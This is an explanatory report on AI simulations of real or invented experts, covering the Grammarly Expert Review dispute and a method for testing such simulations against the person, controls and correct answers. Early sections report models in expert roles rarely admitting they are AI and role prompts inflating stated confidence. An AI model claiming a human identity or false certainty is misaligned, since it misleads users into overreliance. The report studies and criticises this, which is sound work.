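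Averaged over the four careers, the share of answers that acknowledged coming from an AI ranged from 2.8 to 74.2 percent across the 16 models. Larger models were not reliably more open about being an AI, across sizes from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. A model's rate in one role also did not predict its rate in another, since some models acknowledged being an AI 55 to 69 percentage points more often as a financial adviser than as a neurosurgeon. Some prompts were worded more boastfully than others, so the profession itself may not be the cause of that difference.

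In a second experiment, Diep kept the neurosurgeon role and varied the instructions. With the original prompt, the models acknowledged being an AI in 22.7 percent of answers. Adding "Always prioritize honesty" raised this only to 26.2 percent, while "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6 percent. Telling the models that they were "roleplaying as" a neurosurgeon lowered it to 12.4 percent, perhaps because that wording presents the fiction as the task. The models could therefore admit to being an AI while keeping the role, and most did so more often when the prompt told them to answer honestly about it. Four of the 16 improved by less than 10 points or got worse with that instruction, so a builder would have to check the model in use.

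The classification method seems sound. The classifying model's labels matched Diep's hand labels on 95 percent of 177 answers. The larger limitation is that every model tested had open weights, so the results may not apply to the assistants most people use.

### Confidence and trust

If a role makes a model's answers sound more certain without making them more accurate, users will rely on them too much. Basil and colleagues' accuracy scores can't detect this because they record which option a model picks, not how certain its answer sounds. A direct test would have the model attach a probability to each answer, with and without the role. If the "world-class expert" role raised average stated confidence from 70 to 90 percent while accuracy stayed at 65 percent, it would have made the model more overconfident.

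Research on users suggests that such a change in manner would affect their trust. Diep cites a 2024 experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which an authoritative conversational style increased people's trust in a chatbot. Telling participants beforehand that its information might be inaccurate did not reduce their trust. Diep also cites a 2026 study by Reani and colleagues of financial decision software. People who saw the software as more humanlike trusted it more, and those who trusted its competence more tended to perceive less risk. These are correlations, so they don't show that the humanlike manner caused the trust.

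Neither study tested the effect of an invented medical career. A claim to have performed thousands of operations could affect trust more or less than a confident tone does. But people who need an expert's help will have trouble noticing when the expertise is missing. In the Dennett experiment, only people who knew the subject saw a clear difference between his answers and the machine's.

### Grammarly's Expert Review

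From August 2025, Grammarly subscribers paying $12 a month could use Expert Review, which relied on the names of real people instead of invented careers. Julia Angwin later sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, and her *Class Action Complaint* (2026) describes what subscribers saw. After a subscriber submitted a draft, the software displayed "finding experts to review your piece", then a message such as "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin". A short biography listed her achievements. Comments then appeared under her name beside passages in the draft, with advice such as "Sharpen the opening" and "Frame legal stakes succinctly". Clicking on a comment brought up a longer suggestion, a note that she had "inspired" it, and a button for inserting sample text into the draft.

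The supposed reviewers included Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and Julie Brill, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission. Others, such as Carl Sagan and the feminist writer bell hooks, were dead. According to the complaint, the company had not asked any of the living ones for permission. Newton quotes a report in The Verge that some of the descriptions gave outdated job titles.

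Subscribers could not pick a reviewer; the software chose names to suit the topic. Newton never managed to bring up the version of himself. In a passage quoted by Language Log, Kaitlyn Tiffany of The Atlantic could not get the tool to show a version of her either, even after giving it many of her own articles and fake ones written by a chatbot. As a result, people struggled to find out how the company was using their names, let alone judge the advice.

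The suggestions that critics published would mostly suit almost any article. By contrast, when Newton himself edited the draft he had submitted, he wondered whether the story of one protest could lead into the wider backlash against AI, and what context that would require. He and the writer went back and forth over several rounds. An editor's skill lies largely in such judgements about what a piece is for. Published books and articles show the finished result but little of the advice their authors give other writers, so even a tool that had absorbed everything King published would have to guess how he edits a stranger's draft.

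Angwin was harsher about the edits under her name. LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026) quotes her as saying they were "making the sentences worse, more complex". One sample sentence was a question about whether Meta might be using intimate data to "fuel its vast business interests in unseen ways". Her comments are weak evidence about the quality of the tool as a whole, because she had a grievance and was discussing a handful of examples, but no one is better placed to judge whether the advice resembled her own.

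Nobody in this dispute tested whether the names improved the advice. A test would require comparing the suggestions with what the same model produces when the prompt names no expert, and hiding the names from the judges. The published examples contain no sign of knowledge that a good general-purpose chatbot would lack.

Criticism grew quickly after Wired described the feature on 4 March 2026. The company first offered to let experts opt out by email, and told Newton that it wanted them to have "greater control over whether their name is used". But it had never informed them about the feature, so they had to learn of it from the news before they could opt out. Angwin learned of it from Newton's article of 9 March and sued two days later. The company then dropped the opt-out and disabled the feature.

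Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, apologised, according to MediaPost's *Grammarly Chief Apologizes For The 'Expert Review' AI Feature*. In an interview described in TechRadar's *The feature was not a good feature*, he said the feature had been bad for both experts and users, and admitted that he had not spent time with it before the controversy. But he called the lawsuit "without merit" and did not accept that the company owed the experts money. He also insisted that the company had removed the feature long before the lawsuit. That is unlikely, because Newton was still using it two days before Angwin filed.

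The company could also point to a disclaimer some way down its support page, which stated that the names were "for informational purposes only" and implied no affiliation or endorsement. One commenter on Language Log argued that "inspired by" conventionally signals that the person named has not authorised something. That convention may be familiar to people in publishing or film but not to a student who sees Angwin's name beside a paragraph. Asaf also notes that several universities had endorsed Grammarly. According to the complaint, someone might follow the advice, get a bad grade and blame Angwin.

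Angwin's legal claims concern the use of her name and identity without consent, so they would apply even if the advice had been good and just like hers. New York has restricted the commercial use of a living person's name without written consent for more than a century. Under California's common law, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant used her identity to its advantage without her consent, and that this injured her. Angwin also seeks the return of profits on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name the feature used without consent, which the complaint estimates is at least hundreds of people.

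Mehrotra plans a platform modelled on YouTube, where experts choose to join, build their own AI versions and receive payment. This would address the complaint about stolen names, and experts who take part could supply unpublished notes or correct bad suggestions. But an expert's permission doesn't by itself make the software edit like that expert, and it might make users more confident that the software does.

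Ordinary chatbots already offer something similar without a list of names. Lance Ulanoff of TechRadar asked Gemini how he would edit an article, then asked the same about the journalist Nilay Patel and Stephen King. Gemini gave detailed answers for all three and wrote conclusions in the styles of Patel and King. Newton thinks Grammarly behaved worse because it chose real people's names and sold a product built around them, but he calls the distinction narrower than he would like.

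The lawsuit is before Judge John G. Koeltl in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. As of June 2026, Law360's case page, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), listed the March filing but no ruling or settlement.

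## How to test a simulated expert before relying on it

Grammarly's owner could have tested Expert Review before launch by asking some of the named writers to edit the same drafts as the software. Anyone considering relying on a simulated expert can run a similar test in eight steps, each of which removes a false impression that a fluent simulation can give.

| Step | False impression it removes |
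|---|---|
| 1. State whether the simulation is for likeness, advice or both | A good likeness gives good advice, or the reverse |
| 2. Collect new cases that the model cannot have seen | The model worked out an answer that it actually remembered |
| 3. Have the real person answer them, and some of them twice | An answer that sounds like the person is the person's answer |
| 4. Run the full simulation, a wrong-name control, a generic expert and the plain base model | The person's data earned a score that the model would have got anyway |
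| 5. Score fidelity and ability separately | A correct answer must be the one the person would give |
| 6. Include questions that the person cannot answer | Every answer draws on the person's knowledge |
| 7. Ask for applications and follow-ups as well as definitions | A model that explains an idea well can also use it |
| 8. Compare stated confidence with correctness | A confident answer is probably right |

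### The purpose and the cases

A law firm that wants to know how a particular judge will react to an argument needs a simulation that responds as the judge would, while someone with a tax problem needs one that gives good advice. Expert Review implied that it offered both. The tester should also decide in advance what score would be good enough, because with four versions and several measures it is easy to find one good score afterwards. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) fixed its measures, comparisons and weights before running any of the 37 models it tested.

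The cases have to be new because a model's training data may include published questions with their answers, which would let the model score well from memory. This problem is called contamination. The best cases for testing a simulated adviser are usually recent, unpublished ones from the real adviser's practice, with the clients' names removed. They should not appear in the material the builder gave the simulation, and the model should not be able to search the web. Material from after the model's training cutoff also works. For a test of literary concepts in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) took some of their examples from poetry competitions too recent for the models to have seen.

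A tester who is short of new cases can alter familiar ones. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), researchers changed one condition in each problem so that the standard method no longer applied, and worked out beforehand what answer that method would give. On the clearest case, seven of nine model configurations gave exactly that wrong answer. Reasoning before answering reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. To test a simulated tax adviser this way, one could raise a client's income just above the limit for a familiar exemption and see whether the simulation still applies the exemption.

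A tester can also invent the whole setting. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) uses made-up physical laws that no textbook contains. None of the 15 runs, five each for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed every part, although the models could describe pieces of the law correctly. Invented worlds protect well against memorised answers, but results from a case very unlike the expert's normal work are weaker evidence of how the simulation would do that work.

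Testers can also check for memorisation directly. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used three established questionnaires in Lithuanian and asked each model to recite the questions, giving it either the question's number or the previous question as a cue. No model recalled more than 4.7 percent of them nearly word for word, and models that recalled more did not score higher in the main test. This makes verbatim memory an unlikely explanation for the scores. A model could still have learned from the English originals or a paraphrase, which this check would not detect.

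### The person's own answers

The real person should answer every case before seeing what the simulation recommends, since a plausible suggestion could influence the answer. The person and the simulation also need the same information and answer options. For example, if an adviser can phone the client and the simulation can't, their answers may differ for that reason, even if the simulation imitates the adviser well.

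Testers should give the person about a quarter of the cases again a few weeks later, without a reminder of the earlier answers. Testers should then judge the simulation's score against the share of answers that the person repeats.

### The wrong-name control and the other versions

The full simulation uses everything the builder has about the person. The builder makes the wrong-name control the same way from another expert's name and data, but the tester scores it against the original person. The generic expert gets only a role, such as "You are an experienced tax adviser", and the plain base model gets only the question. All four must use the same underlying model, settings and answer format, because differences in these could also affect the scores.

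Comparing the full simulation with the plain model shows the effect of everything the builder added. Comparing the full simulation with the generic expert shows whether the person's name and data improve performance more than a job title would. Only the wrong-name control shows whether the gain is specific to this person. In Badanin's chess test, about a fifth of the apparent gain from using a player's correct name came from naming any top player.

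The control should be built from another expert who works in the same field, has similar experience and supplies a similar amount of data. A simulated tax adviser would easily beat a control built from a novelist because the adviser's files are about tax. A stricter version keeps the data and changes only the name, which tests whether the name itself affects the answers. With several experts, the tester can score every simulation against every expert, and each simulation should match its own expert best. With hundreds of people, the tester only needs to reassign existing predictions to the wrong people, as Ahn and colleagues did with survey participants.

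A builder who has collected a lot of data should also test a version that uses only a short profile. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes an analysis of the Twin-2K-500 simulations in which accuracy was 0.765 with demographic facts and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers. A few profile facts also predicted the simulations' answers better than they predicted the real people's. The sample was too small to rule out an improvement in correlation, but the results give no reason to assume that more data makes a simulation more accurate.

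Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed profiles one fact at a time. Switching a simulated employee between manager and non-manager moved the answers by an average of 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46 between the two groups. Switching gender moved them by only 0.06, and the real men and women did not differ significantly. This shows that the models use the profile and that their average response is about right, but not that they predict any particular manager correctly.

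Changing one detail about a simulated person can also change others. Zhang and Ma point out that telling a model someone is 65 may also lead it to simulate someone who is retired, less healthy or on a lower income. A tester who changes an adviser's age and gets more cautious advice therefore can't be sure that age itself is the reason.

### What the scores measure

The tester gives each answer two marks, one for fidelity to the person and one for correctness. Later events can sometimes settle what was correct. Otherwise, independent specialists can decide without knowing who or what produced each answer. If the specialists disagree about a case, the case can still count towards fidelity but not towards correctness.

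A tester also has to ask whether the score measures what it is meant to measure, which psychologists call construct validity. A spelling test may give the same result every time and still be a poor measure of editing skill. Zhang and Ma start from Cronbach and Meehl's view that a concept such as extraversion gets its meaning from its relations to other traits and to behaviour. They also use Embretson's distinction between the processes that produce an answer and the pattern of relations between a score and other measures. A simulated person could give many of the right answers even if the processes that produce them are wrong and its scores don't relate to other measures as they should.

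Zhang and Ma found signs of failure on both. They tested whether simulations of Twin-2K-500 participants reproduced 16 effects that the real participants had shown in experiments on judgement. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced between 5 and 11. In a scenario about a vaccine with a small risk, roughly 45 percent of people typically refuse it, but simulations using five of the models refused it only 0.2 to 9.4 percent of the time. People's estimates of the number of African countries usually drift towards an arbitrary number they have just seen. Three of the models showed little of this drift and gave the correct answer, 54, in 93 to almost 100 percent of cases. They apparently recalled the fact instead of making the kind of estimate the question was meant to reveal.

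The personality results were better. Simulations did best with the full record and nearly as well with only the parts most relevant to personality. Their answers usually fell into roughly the same groups of related questions as people's answers. But in Zhang and Ma's main comparison, no simulation reproduced how strongly each question was tied to its trait, and the strength of that tie differed significantly for more than half of the questions. The same neuroticism score may therefore mean something different for a simulated person than for a real one.

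Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė asked similar questions about simulated survey respondents. Their human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work. Each of the 37 models answered as 100 of these employees, using a profile of 11 facts about each person, such as age, role and sector. The researchers compared the simulated and human data on the distribution of answers, the relations between answers and the differences between groups, and combined the results into an overall score from 0 to 1.

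| Source of the answers | Similarity to the human data |
|---|---|
| The same 100 employees' real answers | 0.89 |
| Statistical model fitted to the other 163 employees | 0.82 |
| Best language model | 0.81 |

The statistical model contains no language model and only generates answers with the same distributions and correlations as the employees' answers it was fitted to. Being fitted to human answers to these questions gave it an advantage, but its result is still a useful warning that a high score can require little understanding.

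When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė repeated the questionnaire 20 times for each of 30 simulated employees, 23 of the 31 language models were also at least as consistent as people. The median model had a reliability of 0.87, compared with a published figure of 0.78 for people. This consistency is not evidence that a model answers as the person it simulates would. People may also change their answers because their circumstances have changed, which doesn't happen to a model that receives the same profile each time.

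Shown one simulated employee and one real one, a simple classifier would rate the simulated one as more likely to be artificial about 99 percent of the time. The simulated employees used the ends of the scale less, and each one's answers varied less from question to question. These differences made the simulated answers a poor basis for predicting real employees' work performance. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a prediction formula to real employees, it explained 28 percent of the variation in performance among other real employees. When they fitted it to simulated employees, its predictions for real ones were on average worse than predicting the same performance for everybody.

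A simulated adviser's recommendations could be right even if its tidy wording makes it easy to tell from a person. Being easy to tell apart matters much more if a researcher wants to replace survey participants with simulations. The models in this audit had only short profiles and mostly ran with minimal reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about a simulation built from long interviews.

The wording of the questions can distort a score too. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality questionnaires to 56 models that were not simulating anybody. Some questions were direct, such as "I worry about things", and others reversed, such as "I keep my cool". If a respondent tends to choose high or low numbers regardless of the question, then

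average answer to direct questions = trait + bias

average answer to reversed questions = 2 × midpoint of the scale − trait + bias

Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 both to direct questions, where a high answer indicates anxiety, and to reversed questions, where a high answer indicates calm. Its anxiety score is 3, the midpoint, and its bias toward high answers is +1. With only direct questions, it would look anxious. Meyer and colleagues attributed 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models to this bias, compared with 9 to 16 percent of the differences between people. The bias was smaller in the most capable models but did not disappear. A tester can guard against it by asking "Should the client claim this expense?" in half of the cases and "Should the client leave this expense out?" in the other half, and by changing the order of the options.

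### Questions outside the person's competence

The test should include some cases that the real person would decline to answer. These might belong to another field, lack an essential fact or refer to a regulation that doesn't exist. The tester should mix them with ordinary cases and count how often the simulation answers when it should decline and declines when it should answer.

Some experts' methods include knowing what to decline. *InvestPhilBench* (Chen and Qu, 2026) tested whether models could reconstruct and apply the documented decision procedures of well-known investors. Warren Buffett's first step is to ask whether he understands the business, and he has said that pharmaceutical companies are outside his competence. A simulated Buffett that assesses a drug company's share price has failed at that step, however good the rest of the analysis is.

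### Potemkin understanding

Asking people to explain a principle is normally a quick way to judge whether they can use it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) argues that how someone explains an idea, or responds to a hypothetical change or a difficult case, can reveal competence even without a track record. Interviewers and examiners rely on this. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that such tests work because people misunderstand ideas in a limited number of predictable ways. Somebody who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the poem wrong.

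A model can pass an exam designed for people without having the ability the exam is supposed to show, because it may go wrong in ways that people don't. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of that name. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme when completing a poem in that form, and then recognised that its words did not rhyme.

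"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports a test of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Each model was asked to define a concept, then to classify examples as fitting it or not, produce an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, its failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for producing and 0.40 for editing.

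Mancoridis and colleagues scaled the classification figure so that 1 means random guessing between two answers. The models misclassified about 28 percent of the examples. The blog post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that this scaling makes the problem look bigger, but it halves all three rates, although the paper describes scaling only the classification results. Its better objection is that the study has no human comparison group, since students also memorise definitions they can't apply. The experiment is still good evidence that a correct definition isn't enough to show competence, but it doesn't establish how much worse models are than people.

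Mancoridis and colleagues also had models generate an example and then judge it in a separate conversation. The models contradicted themselves in about 11 percent of cases overall, with rates from 2 percent for o3-mini to 32 percent for GPT-4o. A tester can run this check without human answers, but it can't detect a model that is consistently wrong.

Newer models still show the gap in some settings. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models on puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. The models solved 63 to 89 percent of the standard puzzles, which ask for one new grid. They then had to use the same rule in five other ways: writing it as a program, recognising correct examples, creating one, repairing a faulty one and working backwards from a result. They succeeded at all five on only 21 to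 58 percent of the puzzles.

Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with a 90 percent chance of passing each of five unrelated tests will pass all five only 59 percent of the time. The models' contradictions are better evidence. When a model wrote a correct program for the rule but got another task wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its own program only 21 percent of the time, so it usually hadn't followed the rule it had stated correctly. On 50 newly made puzzles, no model passed all five tasks more than 8 percent of the time, though these puzzles were probably harder and the models mostly ran with low reasoning effort.

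A model can be better at judging whether an answer is acceptable than at listing all the acceptable answers, and the size of this gap depends on how the model runs. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that, with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 was 26 percentage points worse at listing than at judging, and Claude Opus 4.8 was 8 points worse. Under a different procedure, the gaps fell to 0.8 and 3.5 points. A tester should therefore use the same model and settings that customers will get.

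In Chen and Qu's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got an overall grade of 0.93 for reconstructing the procedures of investors such as Buffett. When Chen and Qu checked each step separately, the best models scored about 0.77, and only 0.57 to 0.62 on new scenarios. These results are preliminary, and different AI judges graded different models. But they suggest that a fluent answer can get a high overall grade even when it leaves out steps the investor would take.

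Follow-up questions make such omissions easier to find. The tester can ask a simulated tax adviser to state a rule, apply it to a client and name one fact that would reverse the recommendation. The tester then presents the same client in a separate conversation, with that fact changed. If the recommendation stays the same, the explanation did not describe how the simulation decides. Varied tasks also reveal more failures than repeated ones. In a small trial with GPT-5.4, Beger and colleagues found at least one failure 25.5 percent of the time with five different tasks, and 20.2 percent of the time when they repeated one kind of task five times.

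### An example with 200 cases

Suppose a company has built a simulation of Elena, an experienced tax adviser. Elena chooses one of four recommendations in each of 200 new cases, and independent specialists agree on which recommendation is correct. Each version of the model answers the same cases and gives a probability that its answer is right. All the numbers are invented.

| | Same answer as Elena | Correct | Average stated confidence |
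|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | 132 (66%) | 142 (71%) | 85% |
| Wrong-name control | 114 (57%) | 139 (69.5%) | 84% |
| Generic expert | 112 (56%) | 141 (70.5%) | 86% |
| Plain base model | 110 (55%) | 140 (70%) | 74% |
| Elena | | 150 (75%) | |

The usual 95 percent margin of error for a share *p* of *n* cases is

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

A score of 70 percent on 200 cases has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, assuming the cases are unrelated. Two hundred questions about the same ten clients would provide less information, so the margin would be wider.

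The full simulation scored a respectable 71 percent, but the plain model scored 70 percent. Since both answered the same cases, the tester can compare them case by case.

| | Plain model right | Plain model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulation right** | 128 | 14 |
| **Simulation wrong** | 12 | 46 |

Only the 26 cases where either the simulation or the plain model was right and the other was wrong can show which is better. The simulation won 14 of these and the plain model 12, and a coin tossed 26 times would produce a split at least that uneven about 85 percent of the time. The difference in accuracy is 1 point, with a margin of about 5 points either way. Comparing them case by case makes the test much more sensitive, since treating the scores as if they came from separate sets of cases would give a margin of about 9 points. The company has no evidence that Elena's data improved the advice,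 though the simulation could still be up to 6 points better.

The data made the answers more like hers. The full simulation matched Elena in 28 cases where the wrong-name control did not, and the control matched her in 10 where the simulation did not. The difference is 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6. If the right name and data made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about once in 200 tests.

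Elena also answered 50 of the cases a second time and repeated her choice in 41 of them, or 82 percent. With so few repeats, the margin of error is about 11 points, but the simulation's 66 percent agreement with her is still clearly lower. The simulation resembles her only partly, since it recommends something different in about a third of cases.

The simulation's stated confidence is misleading. In 120 cases its confidence averaged 95 percent, but it was right in only 90 of them, or 75 percent. In the other 80 its confidence averaged 70 percent, and it was right in 52, or 65 percent. The ten-point difference in accuracy could be due to chance, so a customer can't rely on high confidence to pick out the better answers. The plain model was nearly as accurate overall and much less overconfident.

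Finally, the tester added 30 questions that Elena had declined because they were outside her field. The simulation answered 26 of them. The company could use this simulation to help junior staff guess what Elena will say before she reviews a file. But it could not honestly sell the simulation as a better source of tax advice than an ordinary chatbot, and it would need to send questions outside her field to somebody else.

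### What different results would justify

Other results would support different uses.

| Result for the full simulation | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| Closer to the person than all three controls, but no more accurate than the plain model | Predicting the person's answers in similar cases, with no claim to better advice |
| More accurate than the plain model, but no closer to the person than the wrong-name control | Offering the advice without the person's name |
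| Closer to the person than the controls and more accurate than the plain model | Both uses, for the kinds of case in the test |
| Closer to the person, but less accurate than the plain model | Anticipating the person's mistakes, but not giving advice |
| No better than the controls on either score | Using the plain model |

If the generic expert is as accurate as the full simulation and both beat the plain model, the job title may have caused the improvement, and the person's data are unnecessary for advice. If the wrong-name control is as accurate as the full simulation and both beat the generic expert, the improvement probably comes from professional material in general. The company could then build a better adviser from several experts' files without pretending it is any one of them.

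A simulated expert can beat the plain model and still not be good enough to rely on. A simulated doctor that raises accuracy from 60 to 70 percent may still be dangerous, so it also has to meet the minimum accuracy the tester set at the start. A pass applies only to the model tested, so a new version needs another test.

An inaccurate simulation may be acceptable when the stakes are low. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė consider simulated respondents adequate for an early indication of an effect's direction. They recommend a statistical model for deciding how many participants a study needs, and they do not support replacing a human sample. Even the early indication needs checking, because pooled answers from their models showed significant indirect effects on four of seven paths where the human data showed none.

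### Cost, absent subjects and changes of mind

Most of the cost is the expert's time. At ten minutes per case, Elena would need about 33 hours for the 200 cases and another 8 for the 50 repeats. Running the models is cheap by comparison, so the three controls add little to the total. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė estimate that their main test of 37 models, each answering for 100 employees, cost between $90 and $160. The company can also reuse Elena's answers to test later models, as long as the cases stay private.

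A smaller test can still catch a bad simulation. With 50 cases, the margin of error at an accuracy near 70 percent is about 13 points. That is narrow enough to identify a simulation that is right only 40 percent of the time, but too wide to detect a modest gain from the expert's data. Halving the margin of the 200-case test would take 800 cases, so a company should run that many only if a few points would change its decision.

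Carl Sagan, whose name Expert Review also used, is dead, so nobody can collect new answers from him. A tester could instead compare the simulation with letters or lectures that have never been online and that the builder did not have. A tester could also use Chen and Qu's method of scoring against documented procedures, though it measures agreement with the written record, not with what the person would say about something new. Former colleagues can judge unlabelled answers, but they may disagree about what the person would have thought. Testers can still measure the simulation's ability on new cases, so a company could show that its simulated Sagan explains astronomy well even if it can't show that Sagan would have explained it that way.

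A living expert who refuses to take part may still make public decisions. The tester can record the simulation's predictions before each decision and check them afterward, as forecasters do with Supreme Court rulings. This takes longer and covers only the decisions the expert makes in public.

Testing is also harder when experts contradict themselves. Elena changed her answer in 9 of the 50 repeated cases, and the tester should ask why before treating either answer as her judgement. She may have misread the file, or the choice may have been so close that both answers were reasonable. Scoring the other 41 cases separately shows how well the simulation reproduces her settled judgement. The tester should also report the score for all 50, because the 9 cases are probably the hardest and leaving them out would make the simulation look better than it is.

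Some contradictions in a person's record are real changes of mind. Chen and Qu note that Buffett called airlines "the worst sort of business", bought $7.7 billion of airline stock in 2016 and sold it at a loss in 2020. A simulated Buffett that always rejects airlines would misstate his view in 2016, and one that blends the three positions wouldn't match his view in any year. The tester has to specify which date the simulation represents and compare its answers with Buffett's own from around that time.

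The simulation also needs to answer each question more than once. GPT-5.4 passed all five of Beger and colleagues' tasks on 185 of 400 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but on only 146 puzzles in both runs. A user who asked about one puzzle could easily have got a good answer in one run and a bad one in the other, even though the totals suggest a stable ability.
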